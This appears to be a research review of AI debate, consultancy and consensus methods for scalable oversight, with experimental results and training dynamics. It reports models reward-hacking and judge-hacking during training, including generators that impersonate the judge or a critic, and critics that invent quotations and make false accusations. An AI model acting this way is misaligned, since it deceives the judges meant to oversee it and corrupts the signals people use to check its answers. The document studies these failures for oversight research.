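Researchers first tested judged debate mainly on reading comprehension questions from QuALITY, hiding the passage from the judge. In 2022, short debates between people did not significantly improve judges' accuracy. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* found in 2023 that debates between skilled people helped, but debates between GPT-4 models did not. In 2024, Khan, Hughes and colleagues got better results from debates between models in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, where human judges reached up to 88% accuracy.

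*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) extended the experiments to nine tasks, with Gemini Pro 1.5 as the debater and mostly weaker models as judges. On three tasks, the debaters could quote an article hidden from the judge. Judges who saw these debates were more accurate than judges answering alone without the article, but not more accurate than judges who could read it. On the other six tasks, which included mathematics, logic and questions about images, weaker judges did little or no better with debate than when answering alone.

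A debater that quotes an article hidden from the judge does much the same job as a search tool. But people overseeing a more capable system may have all the relevant material in front of them and still not understand it. Later experiments have therefore mostly let the judge see all the material.

### Why consultancy is easy to beat

Kenton and colleagues found that debate beat consultancy on every task, but they consider consultancy a weak baseline. The consultant had to defend the wrong answer half the time, so a judge who always believed it would be right only half the time.

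For *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), Rahman, Issaka and colleagues recruited 68 people with mainstream or sceptical views about COVID-19 to judge factual claims about the disease. In 448 sessions, two GPT-4o debaters argued opposite sides, and the judges' accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1%. In another 448, a single GPT-4o consultant argued for a randomly assigned side, and accuracy fell from 61.4% to 60.0%.

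The 60.0% is an average of two very different results. People were right 84% of the time when the consultant defended the truth and 37% of the time when it defended a falsehood. Suppose the consultant could choose its own answer, chose correctly with probability p, and was as persuasive as before. People's accuracy would be

0.84p + 0.37(1 − p)

The human judges' accuracy with a consultant reaches debate's 70.1% when the consultant is right about 70% of the time. A consultant that is right more often would have helped them more than debate did. Debate is more useful when the consultant is unreliable or deceptive, which random assignment imitates.

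Kenton and colleagues also tried *open consultancy*, in which the consultant chooses which answer to argue for. Judges found the consultant equally convincing whether its answer was right or wrong. When the researchers added an opponent, judges accepted right answers slightly less often and wrong answers much less often.

### A critic that may agree

Elasky and colleagues let both debaters decide what to argue. One copy of a model, the proposer, writes an answer. Another copy, the critic, reads it and says whether it agrees. Both then argue for their positions, and a smaller model judges whether the answer is correct. The baseline is open consultancy, which also doesn't force a model to defend something it considers false. The tasks were 976 competitive-programming problems and 120 ARC-AGI-2 puzzles that require working out a rule from pairs of coloured grids and applying it to a new grid.

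The researchers measured the judge's success with *macro-F1*. For each of the two verdicts, "correct" and "incorrect", they calculated

F1 = 2h / (2h + e)

where h is the number of answers that rightly received that verdict and e is the number that wrongly received it or wrongly missed it. Macro-F1 is the average of the two results. If 60 of 100 answers are right and a judge accepts all 100, its accuracy is 60%. Its F1 is 0.75 for "correct" and 0 for "incorrect", so its macro-F1 is only 0.375. The measure penalizes judges that approve everything, which was a common fault after consultancy.

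Debate raised macro-F1 by 14 to 16 points for three pairs of models and by no detectable amount for two. The rates of wrong verdicts show the same split:

| Debater and judge | Judge sees only the answer | After consultancy | After debate | Critic's own stance | Macro-F1, debate minus consultancy |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash (puzzles) | 24% | 19% | 8% | 9% | +14.0 points |
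| Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 (puzzles) | 37% | 30% | 19% | 22% | +15.7 points |
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B (code) | 22% | 20% | 12% | 11% | +14.0 points |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B (code) | 17% | 18% | 17% | 20% | +1.4 points |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B (code) | 25% | 24% | 22% | 24% | −0.2 points |

Debate helped when the critic was much better than the unaided judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. In those three pairs, the judge ended up about as accurate as the critic, so an overseer could have done nearly as well by using the critic's stance directly, provided the critic was honest. The prompts gave the critic little incentive to deceive, since they described a collaborative review in which both debaters could win. The results show that a capable, cooperative critic can help a weaker judge, but not that debate protects the judge from a debater that tries to deceive it.

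Because the critic was free to agree, its agreement carried information. The published counts give these rates:

| Debater | Answers that were right | Right when the critic agreed | Wrong when the critic disagreed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 63% | 88% | 97% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 61% | 74% | 92% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 74% | 91% | 85% |
| gpt-oss-120B | 68% | 79% | 83% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 65% | 81% | 67% |

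A critic's agreement multiplied the odds that an answer was right by between 1.8 and 4.5. Its disagreement was stronger evidence, multiplying the odds that an answer was wrong by about 4 for Qwen3.5-35B and by at least 10 for the other models. Critics rarely rejected right answers but accepted many wrong ones. Opus 4.6 and gpt-oss-120B each accepted about half of the wrong answers.

When critics accepted a wrong answer, they had usually adopted the proposer's interpretation of the problem and checked the answer against that instead of the original question. In a pilot on mathematics problems, for example, a proposer wrongly concluded that 25 students needed 300 candies. The critic confirmed the arithmetic without checking the proposer's interpretation.

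### Whether the judge checks the objection

A good objection helps only if the judge acts on it. In one programming problem, the task was to build a tree with n nodes whose subtree sizes add up to a given total. The smallest possible total is 2n − 1, but the proposer's program accepted any total of n or more. A judge that saw only the program tried a few easy inputs and approved it. After the critic pointed out the correct minimum, the judge tested three nodes with a total of 3, found that the program built a tree with a total of 5, and rejected the program.

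The gpt-oss judge handled a similar objection badly. The critic correctly warned that a program would fail when n was 0. The judge wrongly replied that the program had a special rule for that case and approved it with 99% confidence.

To see how common each pattern was, Elasky and colleagues had Claude Opus review samples of the judges' reasoning. When gpt-oss-20B reached a correct verdict, it had done its own checking 67–82% of the time without a critic, but only 16–31% of the time with one. Qwen3-4B's rate also fell, from 61–67% to 25–53%, while the judges that benefited from debate checked at least 78% of the time in every format. No person verified these reviews, but the drop for gpt-oss-20B is too large to be explained by small labelling errors.

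The researchers conclude that debate needs a critic that classifies answers better than the judge and a judge that checks the critic's claims. They could not test these conditions separately with their five pairs of models, because the two pairs that did not benefit from debate met neither condition. The pairs that did benefit were also the most capable.

The size of the gain also depended on the judge's prompt. The original prompt told the judge to distrust the proposer's defence and construct its own test. In one case, this seems to have led the judge to invent a bug in a correct program that both debaters had rightly approved. The researchers removed these instructions, tried a stronger judge, and then did both, using the same debates between Qwen3.5-122B models:

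| Judge | Prompt | Macro-F1 after consultancy | Macro-F1 after debate |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Qwen3.5-35B | Original | 0.692 | 0.833 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Simpler | 0.774 | 0.847 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Original | 0.805 | 0.837 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Simpler | 0.820 | 0.839 |

Debate's score hardly moved, while consultancy's rose with each improvement. The simpler prompt removed about half of debate's original 14-point advantage over consultancy, and when a stronger judge was also used, the remaining gap could be due to chance. However, the simpler prompt lowered gpt-oss-20B's scores in every format, partly because the model more often returned verdicts that the software could not read.

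Rebuttals made no measurable difference. In the three pairs that benefited, judges gave the same verdict on 94–99% of questions whether they read the whole debate or only the answer and the critic's opening statement. Adding a second consultant didn't reliably help either, so the gain on the programming problems comes from a single independent check, not just from using more computation. That check takes much less computation than a full debate. Rebuttals might still matter in training, which this experiment did not test.

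Faulty answer keys can hide the benefit of debate or make it look harmful. In the researchers' earlier experiments on BigCodeBench, a set of programming tasks, judges seemed to approve 90% of wrong programs after debate, compared with 30% when they saw only the program. The researchers traced this largely to errors in the tasks. For example, the instructions for one task said to list dates including both the start and end date, which gives ten dates for 1 to 10 January, but the test passed only programs that returned nine. Both debaters wrote programs that followed the instructions, the judge approved them, and the benchmark counted the approvals as mistakes.

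### Human judges and their prior beliefs

A judge who gives the right answer after a debate may have believed it beforehand. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* controls for this by asking judges for an answer before and after the debate. The researchers also balanced the groups so that about half the judges started with a false general belief about the topic. For example, someone who thinks supersonic airliners never existed is likely to misjudge a specific claim about how the United States regulated them in the 1970s. The debaters were copies of Claude Opus 4.5, each assigned a side.

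People's accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate, while consultancy left it almost unchanged (51.3% before and 48.8% after). The increase probably overstates the effect of debate, because the debate group started below the 50% expected from guessing between two options and would have improved somewhat just by guessing again. But another group, who read debates before discussing them with one another, improved from 52.0% to 63.0%. Across both groups, accuracy after debate was about 61%, clearly better than guessing.

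People's confidence also helped show which of their judgments to trust. Of the judgments made with at least 75% confidence after the debate, 74% were right. Raising the threshold to 85% barely improved accuracy, to 75%, and left only 28% of the judgments.

Rahman and colleagues measured calibration more directly with the *Brier score*, the average squared difference between a person's stated probability of being right and the outcome, which is 1 if they were right and 0 if not. Lower scores are better, and someone who always claims to be 50% sure scores 0.25. People did slightly better than that after debates, scoring 0.231, and worse after consultancy, scoring 0.335. They were right about 70% of the time after debates, so they would have scored about 0.21 if they had claimed 70% confidence every time. They were overconfident after both procedures, especially when they said they were more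 than 80% sure.

Debate also made people with mainstream views less likely to abandon a correct answer, which they did in 8.6% of debates and 22.9% of consultancy sessions. Debate and consultancy had similar effects on people with sceptical views, and debate's 4.7-point lead in final accuracy could be due to chance.

### Model judges

Models benefited less consistently. In the study with Opus 4.5 debaters, these were the results for six of the model judges before the researchers tried to give them any particular belief:

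| Judge | Before debate | After debate |
|---|---:|---:|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only the gain for GPT-5.2 and the loss for Gemma are large enough to rule out chance. Most of these judges already knew most of the answers, so the debaters had little to teach them. Gemma's final accuracy was close to random guessing, as one would expect if it found true and false arguments equally convincing. By contrast, GPT-4o judges in the COVID-19 study were right 69.8% of the time after debates, about as often as people. The debaters in that study could give the judge new information by citing reference sources.

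The researchers also used prompts to give model judges true or false general beliefs, which lowered their starting accuracy to about 50%. Debate then raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy to 60.1% and GPT-4o's to 60.9%, but did not clearly help GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash or Claude Sonnet 4. These results are hard to interpret because the researchers instructed each judge both to answer from an assigned point of view and to change its mind if it heard strong reasons. A judge that kept a false belief may have understood the debate but followed the first instruction.

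### Panels that have to agree

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* also tested panels of judges. Each panel had three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, which read a debate and then settled on an answer in one of four ways. In half the panels, most of the judges held a false belief, so accuracy near 50% was to be expected.

| How the panel decided | Final accuracy |
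|---|---:|
| Discussion until all agree | 44.0% |
| Discussion without having to agree | 50.0% |
| Majority vote | 53.8% |
| Vote weighted by confidence | 55.3% |

Panels that had to reach consensus did significantly worse than all the others. Discussion lowered their accuracy from 92.6% to 81.9% when most judges had started with a true belief. When most had started with a false one, the published averages imply that accuracy stayed at about 5–6%.

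Judges in the minority changed their answers 53.8% of the time when the panel had to agree and 25.1% when it didn't. Even when agreement wasn't required, a lone judge with the right answer gave it up more often (25.8%) than a lone judge with the wrong answer corrected it (17.7%). In panels of different models, lone judges gave up right answers less often (18.7%) than they corrected wrong ones (25.8%). Panels of seven judges drawn from different models improved from 58.3% to 64.3% through discussion. But the researchers also gave those judges different personas, so the benefit may not come from using different models.

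Discussion did not improve people's accuracy either. In the groups that talked after reading a debate, accuracy was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after.

### Steering the debaters toward consensus

Jiang and colleagues want the debaters themselves to agree. In their method, *disagreement resolution*, two models list their points of conflict, say which model has the stronger argument on each, and then keep their own answer or adopt the other's. They stop when they agree or after five turns. If they still disagree, the judge should at least have a narrower dispute to settle. The researchers tested the method on 620 difficult multiple-choice questions on which two models had given different answers, one of them right. In their version of debate, neither model could change its answer.

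As mentioned earlier, judges did better with this method than with standard debate. The other baselines make the 12.9-point difference less impressive:

| Source of the final answer | Average accuracy |
|---|---:|
| Judge alone | 19.6% |
| Judge after debate | 49.2% |
| Judge after reading each model's separate case | 57.0% |
| Judge after disagreement resolution | 62.1% |
| Stronger model's first answer, without a judge | 64.6% |

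Debate did worse than showing the judge two separate arguments, so much of the 12.9-point gap reflects how badly debate worked here. Disagreement resolution beat the separate arguments by 5.1 points on average, but the result depended on the models. Disagreement resolution was 13.0 points better for GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking and 2.8 points worse for GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4. On average, it did slightly worse than using the stronger model's first answer, although an overseer might not know in advance which model was stronger.

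The 62.1% accuracy is also a poor measure of the judge's ability. The models reached consensus on at least 96% of questions, and one of the two judges, GPT-4o-mini, accepted 605 of 607 agreed answers. The measured accuracy is therefore almost entirely that of the models' consensus, and a judge that approved every agreed answer would have scored about the same.

To check that the stronger model wasn't responsible for the result, the researchers repeated the comparison on questions selected so that each model started out right about half the time. Averaged over all combinations of models, judges and tests, accuracy was 59% with disagreement resolution and 42% with debate. Choosing one of the two original answers at random would have given about 50%, so disagreement resolution moved the models only slightly toward the truth. The odds that their agreed answer was right were about 1.4 to 1, lower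 than the 2.3 to 1 in the earlier example for a blind answer shared by two nearly identical models, though these questions were much harder. On questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-level problems, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 moved away from the truth, and accuracy was only about 35%.

The method's advantage over debate also disappeared with better judges. For GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, it was 6.3 points ahead of debate with the weakest judges and about 3 to 4 points behind with stronger ones. Jiang and colleagues assume that the models are honest. A judge that accepts nearly every consensus would not notice if one model only pretended to be persuaded.

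## What happens when models are trained to win debates or to agree?

A judge's approval or agreement between models can be good evidence that an answer is right but a bad target for training. In reinforcement learning, each of a model's responses gets a score, called a reward, and training makes high-scoring responses more common. Even if the scores track correctness among the responses a model gives before training, training changes those responses and favors any that score well for other reasons.

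Suppose 60% of a model's answers are right, 39% are ordinary wrong answers, and 1% are wrong answers containing a trick that impresses the judge. The judge approves 90% of the right answers, 30% of the ordinary wrong ones and 95% of those with the trick. In a simple model of training, each round multiplies the share of each kind of answer by its approval rate, then rescales the shares to add up to 100%.

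| Rounds of training | Answers the judge approves | Answers that are right |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 67% | 60% |
| 1 | 80% | 81% |
| 5 | 90% | 98% |
| 76 | 93% | 50% |
| 150 | 95% | 2% |

Accuracy rises at first because training quickly removes ordinary mistakes. It then falls almost to zero while approval keeps rising. Researchers call this *reward hacking*, or *judge hacking* when a model wins by exploiting a judge's weaknesses instead of being right.

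### Training debaters to win

In debate, an opponent has an incentive to expose such tricks. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, trained a small Llama model to argue assigned sides of QuALITY questions before a judge who could not see the story. As the debaters improved, the judge's accuracy rose by 4 percentage points. Training a consultant made it more persuasive but did not make the judge more accurate.

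The trained debaters quoted nearly twice as much of the story as they had before training, while the consultant quoted 70% less. Refutation seemed to matter little, because the judge was right 77% of the time after debates and 75% after reading two consultants' separate cases side by side. The debaters were assigned their answers, so this experiment could not test whether debate training teaches a model to answer correctly.

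Google DeepMind researchers tested that in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, published in August 2026. RLAIF stands for reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which a model supplies the rewards. One model, similar to Gemini 2.5 Flash, attempted a competition-style mathematics problem as the generator, then wrote a short critique of the solution as the critic. A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, judged whether the generator's final answer was correct. The judge could solve about two-thirds of the problems itself, and the researchers kept it unchanged throughout.

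The judge gave eight verdicts on each debate. The generator's reward was the share of verdicts that accepted the answer, and the critic's was the remaining share. For example, six acceptances gave the generator 0.75 and the critic 0.25. The critic was there only to make the reward more accurate. After training, a developer would use the generator's first answer without running a debate.

| Source of the generator's reward | Peak accuracy on new problems |
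|---|---:|
| Judge without a critic | 72.6% |
| Judge with a critic | 74.7% |
| True answers | 77.3% |

Adding the critic produced a small gain of two points, which closed about 45% of the gap between training with the judge alone and training with true answers. The paper reports a 99.9% probability that the gain is real but describes this figure as overconfident, because the calculation treats repeated attempts at the same problem as independent.

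The more important difference came after the peak, when accuracy fell without a critic but stayed near its peak with one. Without a critic, the reward kept rising even as accuracy fell, as in the invented example. A developer needs true answers to find the peak, so a developer without them who trained without a critic would probably end up below 72.6% accuracy.

### How well the judge's verdicts tracked the truth

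The researchers measured judge hacking with the *Matthews correlation coefficient*, which is 1 when the judge's verdicts always match the truth and 0 when they are unrelated to it:

(TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

TP is the number of right answers the judge accepts, TN is the number of wrong answers it rejects, FP is the number of wrong answers it accepts, and FN is the number of right answers it rejects. Suppose 70 of 100 answers are right. A judge that accepts 63 of the right answers and 9 of the wrong ones has a coefficient of 0.61. If the judge later accepts 69 of the right answers and 27 of the wrong ones, the generator's average reward rises from 0.72 to 0.96, but the coefficient falls to 0.20.

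In the DeepMind experiment, the coefficient fell steadily without a critic and stayed stable for much longer with one. Without a critic, the generator learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge or a critic, and about 90% of its solutions did this by 30% of the way through training. The judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. With a critic, the generator did not learn to impersonate anyone, though it still skipped steps and sometimes declared a problem flawed.

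Training also changed how reliably the critic's response indicated whether an answer was right. In Elasky and colleagues' experiments, where critics received no such training, a critic's agreement was a useful sign that an answer was right. The DeepMind critic was usually prompted to confirm correct solutions, and early in training it often conceded. But confirming a solution helps the critic's opponent win, and late in training the critic rarely conceded. Its objections therefore became a weaker sign that an answer was wrong.

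### When the critic hacks the judge

The critic also learned to exploit the judge. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* reports that in preliminary runs without a limit on critique length, the critic wrote longer and longer critiques and won nearly every debate, and accuracy collapsed. The researchers then limited critiques to 50, 100 or 150 words, which kept the game balanced. They believe that judge hacking is the default outcome of debate training without such restrictions. However, a critic may need more than 150 words to explain a subtle mistake.

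A critic that wins every debate ruins the training because the generator gets no reward for any answer, right or wrong. But the generator can still learn when the critic often misleads the judge. Suppose the critic persuades the judge to reject 80% of right answers and 95% of wrong ones. The judge is then mistaken about most right answers, but a right answer still gets four times as much reward on average as a wrong one.

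This may explain the results of a concurrent experiment that *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* compares with its own. In that experiment, the critic learned to win with spurious objections and judge hacking grew worse, yet the generator's answers became more accurate. The debaters were copies of a Qwen3 model that could already solve most of the problems, so the experimenters restricted the length of its reasoning. The DeepMind researchers used harder problems and more capable models, but their critic also hacked the judge until they limited the length of its output. The two experiments differ in too many ways to show which difference mattered.

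Even with the limit, the arguments were often poor. When the researchers weakened the judge by turning off its reasoning and restricting its replies to under fifty words, the critic made up quotations and falsely accused the generator of misreading the problem. Letting the generator rebut the critic made the judge's verdicts more reliable and raised accuracy nearly to the level reached with the stronger judge. But the generator's rebuttals relied on capital letters and accusations, so the reward can improve the answers without making the debates honest.

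The judge may be part of the difficulty. In a separate test, the researchers trained only the critic, using true answers. The critic learned to classify solutions as right or wrong reasonably well, but was slow to learn how to convince the judge of the correct verdict.

### Whether the critic needs training

If a critic's main value is to point out mistakes, an untrained one might be enough. Arcadia Alignment, a research group, tested this in 2026 using *best-of-N* selection, a substitute for reinforcement learning that takes less compute. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions to each problem and 50 critiques of each solution. The researchers then calculated what would happen if the generator submitted the solution the judge rated highest out of N, and the critic submitted the critique that most lowered the judge's rating.

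The 28 problems involved programming, formal proofs and grid puzzles. Without a critic, choosing the judge's favorite solution lowered accuracy on the programming problems but raised it by about 20 points on the puzzles. Adding a critic generally helped, but choosing the most damaging of ten critiques instead of an ordinary one made no detectable difference. The researchers consider this result inconclusive because their estimates were too noisy to detect a small benefit.

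Best-of-N also cannot reproduce everything that happens in training. If a trick appears in one response in a thousand, choosing the best of ten responses will find it only about 1% of the time. Reinforcement learning can make the trick more common each time it succeeds, and apply it to other questions. An untrained critic may handle the mistakes a model makes now but not the tricks the model would learn over a long training run. In preliminary DeepMind runs, fixed critics did no better than no critic, which suggests the critic has to improve along with the generator.

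### Rewarding the majority answer

A model can be trained to agree without a judge or an opponent. In *TTRL* (test-time reinforcement learning), Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained models on test questions without giving them the answers. For each question, the model wrote 64 answers, each without seeing the others. The software treated the most common answer as correct and gave a reward of 1 to each response that matched it and 0 to the rest.

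This reward strengthens whichever answer already leads. Suppose a model chooses between two answers to each question, and each round of training makes it answer as a majority of three of its own blind answers would have. If it gives the right answer with probability p before a round, the probability afterwards is

p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

| Round | Right answer starts ahead | Wrong answer starts ahead |
|---:|---:|---:|
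| 0 | 60% right | 40% right |
| 1 | 65% | 35% |
| 2 | 72% | 28% |
| 3 | 80% | 20% |
| 4 | 90% | 10% |
| 5 | 97% | 3% |

If the right answer starts out more likely than the wrong one on 70% of the questions, training raises average accuracy from 54% to 69%. The chance that three blind answers agree rises from 28% to 92%, whichever answer started out more likely. Before training, three answers that agree are right 61% of the time, compared with 54% for a single answer. After training, they are right 70% of the time, compared with 69% for a single answer, so the model's agreement with itself has lost most of its value as evidence.

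The measured gains were large on AIME 2024, where Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved from 12.9% to 40.2%. The trained models could also beat a majority vote among the original model's answers, which is impossible in the two-answer example. One likely reason is that practice on one question helps with others. On GPQA, the changes were much smaller, ranging from a loss of 1.4 points to a gain of 4.9 across six models. Majority answers are probably less reliable there because wrong answers coincide more often on multiple-choice tests.

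Zuo and colleagues explain the AIME gains partly by what they call a "Lucky Hit". At the start of training, the most common answer was right on only 37% of the problems, yet 92% of the rewards were correct. Most responses were wrong in different ways, so they didn't match the most common answer and correctly received no reward.

However, the share of correct rewards can be misleading. Suppose ten responses are all wrong, two of them agree, and the other eight all differ. Eight of the ten rewards are correct, because those eight wrong responses earn nothing. But the two that agree are rewarded for the same mistake, so training on that question strengthens it.

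### Right answers that disappear

*Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Lin, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) tracks individual problems through this kind of training. Across three models, it classes 21.6% of problems as degraded, meaning the model's accuracy on them fell, and only 0.7% as newly learned. The "newly learned" category is much stricter, because it excludes problems that the model could sometimes solve before training and solved more reliably afterwards.

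The damage varied by model. On MATH-500, Llama-3.2-3B got worse on 53.8% of problems, compared with 13.8% for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.8% for Qwen3-4B. Llama's average accuracy still rose from 43.9% to 52.1% because its gains on other problems outweighed these losses, so the losses can't be seen from the average alone.

On the problems that Llama ended up getting wrong or doing worse on, the right answer won the vote about 58% of the time early in training and almost never by the final third. The two-answer example can't explain this reversal, because a leading answer in that example only grows stronger. Real votes, however, are partly random. If the model gives the right answer 52% of the time, the wrong one will still win about a third of votes among 64 responses, and each win makes the wrong answer more likely to win again. Training on other problems may also change which answer the model gives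 most often.

Lin and colleagues found that the majority answer changed often at first, then settled before accuracy visibly fell. They used these changes to adjust the training, for example by giving a small reward to any minority answer with at least a quarter of the votes. With these adjustments, Qwen2.5-7B averaged 45.5% accuracy over four tests, compared with 42.3% with ordinary majority rewards. The largest gain was on AIME 2025, from 15.6% to 24.1%, but that test has only 30 problems.

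### Collapse into one answer

Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) found in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* that majority voting can cause an extreme form of reward hacking, although Zuo and colleagues suggest that it mitigates the problem. Shafayat's team trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with the same kind of reward on larger collections of problems. At first, the model improved about as fast as it did with true answers. On the hardest collection, of 17,398 problems, accuracy peaked after roughly 400 to 600 training steps and then collapsed, just as the agreement reward suddenly rose.

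After the collapse, the model wrote nearly random text followed by almost the same final answer to every question. A model that ignores the question and answers "1" every time earns the full reward, because all its responses match the majority. This differs from the earlier example, in which the model became more certain about each question separately.

Shafayat and colleagues saw no such collapse when they trained on the 30 problems of AIME 2024. They suggest that with so few problems, the model soon settles on one answer to each, after which the reward no longer changes the model. With a large supply of new problems, training keeps rewarding a shortcut that works on all of them. This may be why Zuo and colleagues, who trained on small tests, had better results.

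Three changes prevented or delayed the collapse:

- stopping early, using a small set of problems with known answers to find the peak;
- taking the majority answers from the original model and keeping them fixed;
- training only on the easiest third of the problems.

Fixed answers help because the model can no longer increase its reward by changing the majority answer. The fixed answers can still be wrong, so training can teach the original model's mistakes. *Co-rewarding* (2025) also attributes the collapse to a reward that the model produces for itself, and prevents the collapse by separating the reward from the model being trained.

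### Training on the outcome of a debate

The majority answer can also come from a group debate. In *Self-Improvement of Language Models by Post-Training on Multi-Agent Debate*, Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2025) had three copies of a small model debate in a single exchange. They then trained the model to prefer responses that supported the final majority over dissenting ones. In debates on MATH, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model improved from 32.8% to 59.7%.

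They compared this with training on the majority of blind answers. The table shows how many percentage points a single model gained when both versions used the same training method, direct preference optimization, which makes one response more likely relative to another:

| Model | MATH, blind majority | MATH, debate majority | GSM8K, blind majority | GSM8K, debate majority |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
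| Qwen-2B | +2.3 | +16.7 | +15.9 | +23.8 |
| Llama-3B | +3.4 | +12.5 | +1.6 | +3.7 |
| Phi-4B | +0.1 | +6.9 | +5.9 | +7.3 |
| Llama-8B | +3.7 | +17.1 | +12.9 | +18.2 |

Debate gave the larger gain in every comparison, but its training prompts also included other agents' reasoning, so better majority answers may not be the only reason. When Samanta and colleagues instead rewarded the blind majority, as Zuo and colleagues had, the two Llama models became 22.3 and 13.5 points less accurate on GSM8K.

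Training also made the debaters agree more. For Qwen-2B on GSM8K, unanimity rose from 13.4% to 43.4%. Some of the increase came from the model learning to finish its answers within the 256-token limit, since the share of responses with no readable answer fell from 13.8% to 0.6%. The gains persisted in tests without that limit. Across models and tests, larger gains in self-agreement went with larger gains in accuracy, but that doesn't show that a unanimous answer to a particular question is more likely to be right than it was before training.

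Training on majority answers worked about as well as training on true ones. With one training method, Llama-8B's debates scored 44.8% on MATH after training on majority answers and 48.6% after training on true answers. On GSM8K, they scored 84.2% and 83.2%, respectively. Samanta and colleagues warn that the method needs a model that is already fairly competent and may amplify its existing biases.

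More recent methods try to limit that damage. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) checks answers with external tools, so a popular wrong answer doesn't necessarily win. *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) criticizes majority rewards for discarding minority responses, which may include the right answer. *SelectTTRL* (2026) keeps the majority reward and only selects which questions to train on. Careful selection may avoid questions where the majority is likely to be wrong, but correcting a wrong majority on the remaining questions requires evidence from outside the vote.

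## How can agreement be used without being misled by it?

Agreement can serve as a confidence score once its user knows how often agreed answers are right on the questions at hand. That takes four steps:

1. Record each agent's blind answer before any exchange.
2. Choose agents from different model families.
3. Measure consensus accuracy on questions with known answers that resemble the ones to come.
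4. Send doubtful cases to a person, or to a check that doesn't rely on the models' opinions.

### Recording blind answers

Blind answers come first because discussion removes most of the disagreement that could warn of a mistake. *Unanimously Wrong* (Wang, Wang and Yang, 2026) measured this effect in a system that answers medical questions. The system samples eight answers from one model. If they differ, it searches medical texts for evidence on the disputed points, gives the model that evidence and the earlier answers, and samples eight more. It stops when all eight agree, or after eight rounds.

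The researchers scored each signal by the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen right answer above a randomly chosen wrong one, where 50% is no better than guessing. On MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, agreement in the last round scored 51% and agreement in the first round scored 68%. The last-round score could hardly be higher, because the system keeps going until the answers agree. Later agreement was also less reliable, with an error rate of 13.4% when the samples agreed at once and 58.2% for questions settled in round four.

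A user can take the answer from the debate and judge its reliability from the blind answers. In *From Debate to Decision*, three rounds of debate made the majority answer more accurate in all eight subjects tested. Engineering improved most, from 67.6% to 80.0%, although one of the three models reached 78.3% by revising its own answers without debate.

### Choosing the agents

Models from different developers tend to share fewer mistakes, but a model's name doesn't always show how closely it is related to another model. Kim and colleagues found that when a Llama 3.2 model that reads images and a Llama 3.1 text model were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 97% of the time, probably because the first was built on a close relative of the second.

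Using models from different families may also not help on some tasks. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested models on Fermi estimation, the rough estimation of unfamiliar quantities, and found that they tended to miss the same items in the same direction. Two models' average errors had a correlation of about 0.65 after adjustments for extreme items, and models from the same family were not detectably more alike than models from different families. A user should therefore count how often the chosen models give the same wrong answer on the task in question.

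### Measuring consensus accuracy

The share of agents or samples that agree is not the probability that they are right, as Ding's results for GPT-4.1 showed. On 28% of the GPQA questions, the model was confidently wrong for every participant who asked it, so more sampling would not have exposed many of its errors.

A user can test the whole procedure on questions with known answers and count how often agreed and disputed answers are right. Agreement is informative only if the agreed answers do better. Small samples leave a lot of doubt. If 90 of 100 agreed answers are right, the true rate could be anywhere from about 82% to 95%. Even if 30 out of 30 are right, the true error rate could be close to 10%.

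The labelled questions also have to match the intended use closely. In *From Debate to Decision*, the same three models debated in the same way in every subject, but their unanimous answers were right 94.7% of the time in mathematics and 68.0% in law. The average over all eight subjects, 85.4%, understates how reliable agreement was in mathematics and overstates it in law.

### Keeping more than one answer

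*From Debate to Decision* proposes Conformal Social Choice, a method that uses labelled questions to decide when a system should act on a debate's answer or ask a person. Each agent gives a probability for every option instead of naming one answer, and the method averages these probabilities.

To calibrate the method, the user runs debates on n labelled questions. Each question gets a score, which is 1 minus the average probability that the agents gave to the right answer. A high score means that the agents thought the right answer unlikely. For an error target α, the threshold is the kth smallest score, where

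k = (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up

With 19 calibration questions and a 10% error target, k is (19 + 1) × 0.9 = 18, so the 18th smallest score sets the threshold. If that score is 0.80, the method keeps every option on a new question that has an average probability of at least 1 − 0.80 = 0.20.

| Option | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 3 | Average | Kept? |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.65 | Yes |
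| B | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.25 | Yes |
| C | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | No |
| D | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | No |

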